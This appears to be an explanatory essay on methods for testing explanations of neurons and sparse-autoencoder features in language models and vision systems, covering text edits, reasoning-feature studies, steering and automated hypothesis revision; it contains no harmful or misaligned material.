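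Pruning can miss context because it stops at half the original activation. If one cue raises the activation to 60% of its original value and a second cue further back supplies the rest, pruning leaves the second cue out of the graph. The two thresholds also multiply, so a text that passes both may activate the neuron only a quarter as strongly as the original did. The graph stores the activation for each path, which reduces this problem. The program discards failed substitutions, but these are hard negatives that would show which similar words the neuron doesn't respond to.

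### How text edits mislead

Pruning the text before the active token moves that token to or near the start, where language models often produce unusual activations, so a change in activation may come from the new position rather than from the missing words. Padding tokens keep the positions fixed, but a row of padding in the middle of a sentence is unlike the model's training text. The experimenter can also replace the deleted words with unrelated text of the same length. If all three edits produce the same result, position and padding are unlikely to explain it.

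Substituting a word can change the tokens in ways a reader doesn't notice. Most tokenisers treat "Wait" at the start of a text and "wait" in the middle of a sentence as different tokens. The museum sentence in the table might therefore fail to activate a unit that responds to "Wait". A rare synonym may split into several tokens, which shifts the position of every token after it. The experimenter should compare the token lists before and after the edit, and try each word in several forms.

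Substitutes may also have the wrong meaning, because a model that fills in blanks selects words that fit the context, which aren't necessarily synonyms. For "The soup was too hot to eat", it might propose "cold" in place of "hot". If the unit stays active after this change, it may not distinguish opposites, like the neuron that GPT-4 explained as detecting "small or minor changes".

Inserting a word can also change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. "Wait, the museum opens at nine" sounds as if someone has just noticed a mistake, so the unit may be responding to the implied change of plan rather than to "wait". "The museum wait opens at nine" avoids this, but the unit might respond to the broken grammar. Inserting an equally common word at the same point, such as "green", would serve as a control, like a sham edit to a photograph. In a model that reads from left to right, an inserted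 word can affect activations only at its own position and later ones, so inserting it earlier in the sentence can change more of them.

A paraphrase changes most of the words at once, so a drop in activation doesn't show which change caused it. The paraphrase can also lose part of the meaning. The one in the table reports the conclusion, but it doesn't show anyone changing course mid-thought. A second paraphrase that keeps "wait" and rewords everything else would help. If the unit stays active on the second paraphrase but not on the first, "wait" probably matters.

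### The search for reasoning features

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. To find SAE features that represent this reasoning, several research groups have compared activations on chains of thought with activations on other text. But chains of thought also differ from other text in style, with many words such as "Let", "So" and "Wait". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used insertion and paraphrase to test whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the style.

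They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must activate reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text. It must not activate on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. And its activation must stay stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of general text from the Pile, a large collection of English writing, and 1,000 passages of reasoning, either from solutions to hard mathematics problems or from answers to general questions. They cut each passage to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum activation. They ranked the features by Cohen's d between the two kinds of text and kept the top 100. Across the 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset, the mean d of the top 100 was between 0.68 and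 1.04, so the features separated the two kinds of text.

A 64-token passage can hold a plan or a few steps but rarely a long argument, which may favour features that respond to stock phrases. The two reasoning datasets also produced very different candidate features. In the two Gemma-3 models from Google, the datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features at any layer, which is hard to reconcile with the features representing reasoning in general.

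### Injecting three tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and the two- and three-token sequences that activated it most on the reasoning text. They then compared 500 passages of general text with 500 passages containing some of these tokens or sequences, which they inserted in eight different ways. In some, they put three tokens at the front, scattered them through the passage or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted two two-token sequences, one three-token sequence, or a token together with a word that often precedes it. Three tokens make up about 5% of a passage.

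They classed each feature by the largest d that any strategy produced. They called a feature token-driven if this d was at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it was 0.2 to 0.5, provided the shift was also statistically significant. They called the remaining features context-dependent. The table lists the configurations with the fewest responsive features, one of those with the most, one from a third model, and the average for all 14 configurations.

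| Configuration | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17, mathematics | 58% | 13% | 19% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general questions | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| All 14 main configurations | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the features in each configuration therefore responded to injected tokens. The paper's conference abstract gives this range for 22 configurations, but it fits only the 14 main ones. The other eight used three more models or other ways of ranking the features, and with them the range is 43% to 96%. (A version from January 2026 reported 59% to 94% across 20 configurations.)

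Taking the best of eight strategies adds little risk of mistaking chance for an effect here. With 500 passages in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so a feature with no real response would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. The choice does affect what the result means, because a feature counts as token-driven even if its tokens produce the effect in only one of the eight arrangements.

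Ma and colleagues compared the strategies in only one configuration, where adding tokens at the front worked best for 70% of features. They conclude that the presence of the tokens is usually enough. Position could also contribute, and so could the disruption of placing three unconnected words before a normal passage. They compared the results with unaltered text rather than text with three random words in front, so they can't separate these effects from the effect of the particular tokens.

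The classes also include some very small shifts. If activations followed a normal distribution, a random injected passage would activate the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time at a d of 0.2 and 71% of the time at a d of 0.8, where 50% is chance.

A large d doesn't necessarily mean strong activation either. Suppose a feature averages 1 on ordinary text with a standard deviation of 2, and reaches 100 on reasoning. If injection raises the average to 3 without changing the spread, d is 1.0 and the feature counts as token-driven, although it is still at 3% of its peak. Ma and colleagues report actual activations for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on mathematics:

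| | Unaltered text | Injected text | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 416.5 | 549.8 | 558.3 |
| Median | 26.2 | 68.5 | 144.2 |

They point out that injection raises the mean activation to the level seen with reasoning. It closes 94% of the gap between the means, but only 36% of the gap between the medians. A few features with very large activations dominate the mean, so the median better describes a typical feature. Of the 14 configurations, this one had the weakest response to injection by their classification, so features in the others may come closer to their natural levels.

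A feature that responds strongly to "therefore" may also respond to reasoning itself. The word is good evidence of reasoning, and a feature could respond both to it and to arguments that don't contain it. Ma and colleagues tested only the context-dependent features with paraphrases. For the other three quarters of the features, the study shows that certain words raise the activation, but not whether the features stay inactive when reasoning appears without those words.

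### Counterexamples for the remaining features

Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 context-dependent features in each configuration, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, each feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages marked with activations, and it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had strongly activated the feature.

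A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then wrote a final interpretation and classified the feature.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as something else with high confidence. None qualified in the 126 further analyses from the other eight configurations either. The paper's table of round counts covers only 153 features, and three of these reached the limit of ten rounds, so some of the 248 may not have had three counterexamples of each kind.

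Some individual cases are very convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B activates on "I" in "First, I need to". Its activation was about the same, 677, whether the rest of the sentence was about planning a solution or wiping a table. It stayed inactive when a paraphrase of a problem about marbles began with "Start by noting". The thresholds in this test are also much stricter than those in the injection test, because the feature must reach at least half its natural peak.

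Other counterexamples are weaker because the label is doubtful. One text "without reasoning" describes somebody working out whether their car tyres need air by finding the recommended pressure and looking for the tyre that seems low. This arguably counts as reasoning, since Ma and colleagues include deliberate planning in their definition. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem because they lose the reasoning in the original. In one original passage, the writer reasons towards an answer about where AI research is heading. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature that tracked deliberation should have become less active on it. Having people label the texts without seeing the activations would show how many counterexamples have doubtful labels.

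Three counterexamples of each kind can refute the claim that a feature activates on all reasoning and only on reasoning, but not the claim that its activation is associated with reasoning to some degree. Suppose a feature responds correctly to 90% of the texts Gemini writes, both with and without reasoning. Ten rounds test it on 50 texts of each kind, and it would fail on at least three of each 79% of the time. Such a feature could still be useful for flagging passages that probably contain reasoning.

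Three quarters of the 153 features in the table failed within two rounds. A feature that was right 90% of the time would fail that fast in only about 0.5% of cases, which suggests that most of these features were much less reliable than that, at least on Gemini's texts. However, Gemini designed the texts to exploit each feature's weaknesses, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how a feature would do on ordinary text. Comparing the feature's activations on a random sample of labelled passages, with and without the suspected phrases, would measure that.

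The definition is also strict enough to exclude features that many researchers would find interesting. A feature for one kind of reasoning, such as proof by contradiction, would fail the requirement to work across domains. The curve units in InceptionV1 might fail a similar test because they are so sensitive to tiny changes in a curve. The study doesn't include a feature known to deserve the label, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass. An artificial unit with a known answer, like those used to evaluate MAIA, could serve as a control.

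### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that respond to cues. They model an activation on reasoning text as a fixed cue of size a in one direction, plus variation of total size b spread evenly over many other directions. A sparse autoencoder with a penalty λ on active features shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. If a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and there are 100 other directions, the cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size, because it is concentrated in one direction. Each of the other coefficients is typically about 0.1, so 95% of them become zero, and the variation keeps only about 1% of its squared size.

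The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that everything about reasoning except the cue is spread thinly over many directions. If backtracking had a steady direction of its own, the same calculation would preserve it. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say it doesn't fully describe how sparse autoencoders train. They also limit their conclusions to single features chosen by contrast. Their tests would not rule out that a feature responds to a mixture of cues and reasoning, or that the model represents reasoning across many features.

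### Steering

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, while the model answered test questions. They added each feature's learned direction to the model's internal vector at twice the feature's maximum activation. On 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal in their abstract, which seems inconsistent with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. An addition this large may simply have disrupted the model, and they tested only one strength.

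Other researchers have improved performance by steering. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report that amplifying their reasoning features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of 7 percentage points. Its method selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks those features by how well they control the model.

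These gains could occur even if the features don't represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait" substantially improved its answers to competition mathematics problems. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often could have the same effect. The results of suppressing features are also hard to interpret. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing features that were important for reasoning also severely damaged the model's ability to produce formal output. This could mean that the features represent both reasoning and formatting, as the paper concludes, or that the intervention damaged the model's writing more generally.

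### Detecting backtracking without "wait"

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer the closest thing to a reply to Ma and colleagues. They accept that features can depend on cue words, but suspect that training the autoencoder on single tokens is one cause. They instead trained one on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, then looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. They fixed the activation threshold for each feature before testing it.

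One study tested a new autoencoder using both paraphrase and insertion. One set of rewritten passages keeps the reasoning but removes the usual cue words, and another keeps the cue words but removes the reasoning. For backtracking, the new autoencoder's feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while features from two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. On the original passages, one of the token-level autoencoders detected reasoning best overall, so a test without rewritten text would have ranked it first.

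Averaging probably accounts for some of this result, because one word contributes only a small part of the average over a long passage. But averaging would only make a feature less sensitive to "wait"; it wouldn't enable the feature to detect backtracking without that word. A feature that misses a third of the rewritten passages would still fail the strict definition that Ma and colleagues use. However, its activation on the other two thirds is much better evidence for a graded response to backtracking than a high activation on passages full of "wait" would be.

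## Revising a hypothesis after failed tests

Ma, Liang and colleagues used token injection and counterexamples from a language model to show that certain features don't detect reasoning. Finding out what such a feature does detect usually takes several rounds of testing and revision:

1. Propose a hypothesis from the top-activating examples.
2. Write down which inputs should activate the unit and which shouldn't.
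3. Build positive cases, hard negatives, and edge cases where the hypothesis is unclear.
4. Measure the activations.
5. If a prediction fails, check that the input was what it was supposed to be, then revise the hypothesis and go back to step 2.
6. Once the hypothesis stops failing, test it on fresh cases that played no part in the revisions.

MAIA runs the first five steps on image units, though it often skips the check in step 5.

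### A neuron puzzle

Bills and colleagues made "neuron puzzles", explanation problems with known answers. Each puzzle has a true explanation, a set of sentences with activations that follow from it, and several false explanations. In one puzzle, the imaginary neuron responds to stopping or preventing, but only when negated. An explainer given top sentences with "didn't stop" and "couldn't prevent" can easily reduce this to "verbs of stopping", because every top sentence has such a verb. This mistake is realistic, since one researcher on the same project found a real neuron that the team called the "don't stop" neuron, and was also the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

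Here is a first test of "verbs of stopping" (the sentences and activations are illustrative):

| Sentence | Type of case | Prediction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rain didn't stop. | Positive | active | 9 |
| The bus stopped at the corner. | Positive | active | 0 |
| Police halted the march. | Positive | active | 0 |
| The lid prevents spills. | Edge case | unclear | 0 |
| Nothing could prevent the flood. | Edge case | unclear | 8 |
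| The rain didn't start. | Hard negative | inactive | 0 |
| She waited at the bus stop. | Hard negative | inactive | 0 |

Two of the three positive cases failed, so the hypothesis is too broad. Negation is the obvious missing condition, but at least two other revisions fit all seven results. Both active sentences use the plain form of the verb ("stop", "prevent"), while the inactive ones have "stopped", "halted" and "prevents". Both also describe something that carries on or happens anyway. The next round needs sentences on which the three revisions disagree:

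| Sentence | Negated verb of stopping or preventing | Plain form of such a verb | Something happens anyway | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rain will stop soon. | inactive | active | inactive | 0 |
| The rain went on all night. | inactive | inactive | active | 0 |
| Nobody stopped the thief. | active | inactive | active | 8 |

Only the negation hypothesis predicts all three results. Another round of tests could check what counts as negated. For example, "He didn't say why he stopped" contains a negation, but the person did stop, so the neuron should stay inactive.

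All of these sentences have shaped the hypothesis, so the final test needs new ones, with other verbs (such as "quit" or "block") and other negations (such as "never" or "without"). Even a perfect score on 20 new sentences does not rule out errors, because a hypothesis that is wrong about 14% of such sentences would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time. If the hypothesis fails and the researcher revises it again, the next test needs another set of new sentences.

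### Finding cases that can fail

A language model that tests its own hypothesis can easily write tests that are too simple. For the hypothesis "verbs of stopping", it might write negative examples about soup or the weather, which almost any hypothesis would pass.

In 2023, OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons, measured the neurons' activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanations. OpenAI reported that this raised the scores, but its announcement didn't say by how much. The scores may understate the benefit because they came from simulation, which often fails to penalise an explanation for being too broad. For example, narrowing "verbs of stopping" to negated ones might hardly change the score even though it corrects most of the errors.

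Harder tests can also come from text that resembles the activating examples but doesn't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, used similarity to find such sentences and report that these exposed biases in existing methods. Random sentences are a poor substitute because few of them contain a verb of stopping without a negation.

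They also had the explainer refine explanations in a tree, so it can follow several revisions instead of committing to one. That would help with the puzzle, where three revisions fitted the first round equally well. Its explanations consist of separate components, so a feature with several meanings doesn't have to fit under one label. They found that both changes improved the explanations.

### Do revisions beat the first explanation?

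In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that tests and revises hypotheses about SAE features of Gemma-2 models. It tests each hypothesis on 24 texts, divided among positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases. It then ranks the competing hypotheses on seven measures and averages the ranks. The measures include F1, Cohen's d and a language model's rating of how well the hypothesis fits the top examples. The agent uses the measures on which a hypothesis scores worst to decide what to revise.

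The first explanation of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". It left out the feature's response to informal French, which all four revisions included.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often one of up to four revisions ranked above the first explanation, with the same language model writing both:

| Language model | Features | First explanation ranked best | A revision ranked best |
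|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These results are weaker than they look, because one first explanation is ranked against four revisions. If all five were equally good and their ranks were independent, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it.

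However, 80% may be too high a benchmark. Nearly identical revisions tend to all beat the original explanation or all lose to it, as the four about French probably would. If all four revisions were identical, the benchmark would be 50%, so Gemini and Claude may have made real improvements. But in four of the five combinations of model and layer, the fourth revision ranked first less often than the original explanation. Comparing only the final revision with the original explanation, on new texts, would show whether revising helped.

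Two of the seven measures, Cohen's d and a significance test, also have a problem. The paper defines them as comparing activations on texts that activate the feature with activations on texts that don't, instead of grouping the texts by what the hypothesis predicts. If the code follows that definition, both measures could look good for any hypothesis.

Picking the hypothesis that scores best on a set of tests also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose five hypotheses each classify about 75% of possible cases correctly, with independent errors. On 24 cases, the best will score about 85% on average. The agent partly corrects for this by continuing until the top hypothesis is stable and newly written negatives produce no more false positives. New negatives can show that a hypothesis is too broad but not that it is too narrow, so the final test needs new positives too.

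### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses failed tests to train the explainer, instead of revising each explanation separately. The training has four steps:

1. A language model learns to describe features from Neuronpedia's existing descriptions. It receives each feature's learned direction as an addition to its own internal activations.
2. For features it hasn't seen, the model writes several candidate descriptions. Another language model writes texts from each one, and the candidate's score is the highest activation on any of its texts.
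3. The training pairs the best candidate with one that scored clearly lower, and makes the model more likely to write the better one.
4. The improved model writes new candidates for a second round of the same training.

The researchers then tested the model on other unseen features. For each description, they counted how many texts written from it activated the feature to more than half its recorded maximum. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, 46.1% and 54.5% of the texts written from the model's descriptions did so, compared with 40.0% and 49.4% for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neuronpedia's default descriptions, the kind the model had originally learned from, reached 21.0% and 27.8%. In a separate comparison of training stages on Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of training on activations raised this measure by 26%, and the second raised it further.

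In this design, the explainer writes a description before anyone has tested that feature, so the description can't be fitted to its own test cases. The improvement over the default descriptions therefore comes from what the model learned about features in general.

The score used in training is less convincing because it is based only on the highest activation among positive cases. Suppose a feature works like the neuron in the puzzle, and a language model writes five texts about "verbs of stopping". If each text has a one in five chance of including a negated verb, there is a 67% chance that at least one will activate the feature. The broad description can then score as well as the correct one. A much too narrow description, such as "didn't stop laughing", can also get the top score.

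The final descriptions were at least more specific to their features than Neuronpedia's. On a measure of how often dissimilar features get similar descriptions, they scored 3.7% for 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's. But a specific description can still cover only part of what activates the feature. Adding hard negatives to the training score would penalise broad descriptions, and adding a random sample of the feature's natural activations would penalise narrow ones.

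### Shared blind spots

A language model that overlooks negation when it writes a hypothesis may well overlook it when it writes the tests. Using a new copy of the same model, as MAIA's evaluation did, keeps the earlier conversation from influencing the tests, but the copy probably overlooks the same things. A different model is a better choice. In *SAEExplainer*, Gemma and Llama models write the descriptions, and GPT-5.4 mini evaluates them. Searching natural text is better still because no model has to generate the case first. Huang and colleagues found many of the extra activations in their audit by searching a corpus.

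The model that supplies the activations can also fail on some inputs. *Letting the neural code speak*, which describes monkey visual neurons in words, used modeled rather than recorded responses to its test images. The researchers trained networks, which they call digital twins, to predict each neuron's response, using recordings from 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, they used the twin to select the 15 images with the highest predicted response from 1.2 million photographs. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a description based on captions of those 15 images, an image generator made new images from the description, and the same twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The researchers also searched for the rotation, size and position of each image that gave the highest prediction.

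In both V4 and V1, the best generated image evoked a response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images for 96.1% of neurons. As a control, the researchers ran the same search over rotation, size and position on random photographs. The photographs reached that threshold for only 8.8% of neurons in V4 and 8.1% in V1, so the search alone can't explain the result.

The control doesn't seem to account for another advantage, though, which is that the figure for generated images uses the best image for each neuron. Even without the search, the best of 15 random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The 99th percentile gives a clearer comparison because the best of 15 random photographs would pass it for about 14% of neurons, while the generated images did so for 84.4% in V4 and 80.6% in V1. The descriptions therefore probably contain a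 lot of information about what the twins respond to.

The real neurons may not respond in the same way. If a twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, tests on the twin will first suggest that hypothesis and then confirm it. To catch such errors, researchers can show the new images to the animal and record the neuron, as Gondur and colleagues did with the photographs their networks selected.

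The researchers did not revise the descriptions after writing them, although they had refined their instructions to Gemini on a small separate set of V4 neurons. The best candidates for revision are the descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons. Images based on these pushed only 56.6% of the tested neurons below the 5th percentile, compared with 23.5% for random images. In V4, the figures were 97.6% and 13.3%. The researchers suggest that language is poorly suited to describing some of the simple visual properties that matter in V1. If so, drawn stimuli might work better than another description.

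### Lists of exceptions

In the first round of the neuron puzzle, the hypothesis "verbs of stopping or preventing, except when they're about buses, marches or lids" fits all seven results as well as negation does, but it is a much worse revision. An explainer can always repair a failed hypothesis by adding the failed case as an exception, but such exceptions don't help predict the neuron's response to new sentences. "The music stopped" would immediately refute this hypothesis. Testing new cases is therefore the main protection against such lists of exceptions.

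Some descriptions that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report had begun to grow this way. One feature's revised description, "Pharmacology and geometry terms with complex noun phrases and Spanish morphology", ranked below the first explanation, which was simply about medical research. The agent had a better option, which is to mark a feature as polysemantic and report all the hypotheses when distinct ones have similar support. *NeuronScope* also keeps a neuron's meanings separate.

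An explanation that lists many items can also do well on positive tests even if some of the items are wrong. *SAEExplainer* describes one feature as responding to the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular Flutter file, the "Zone" class, and the concepts "async" and "Future". A text containing nearly all of these activated the feature at 135.5, above its recorded maximum of 80.6. This is strong evidence that something in the text activates the feature, but not that every item does. Deleting the items from the text one at a time would show which ones matter.

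*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language-model judge to screen for such lists. The judge is instructed to accept a comma-separated list only if its terms describe a single property of the text around the strongest activation. "Stop, quit, halt" would pass, but "pharmacology, geometry, Spanish word endings" probably wouldn't. Because the screen is meant to select features with one clear meaning, it would also reject an accurate description of a polysemantic unit. For those units, the experimenter can write positive cases for each meaning with the other meanings absent, and drop any meaning that doesn't activate the unit.
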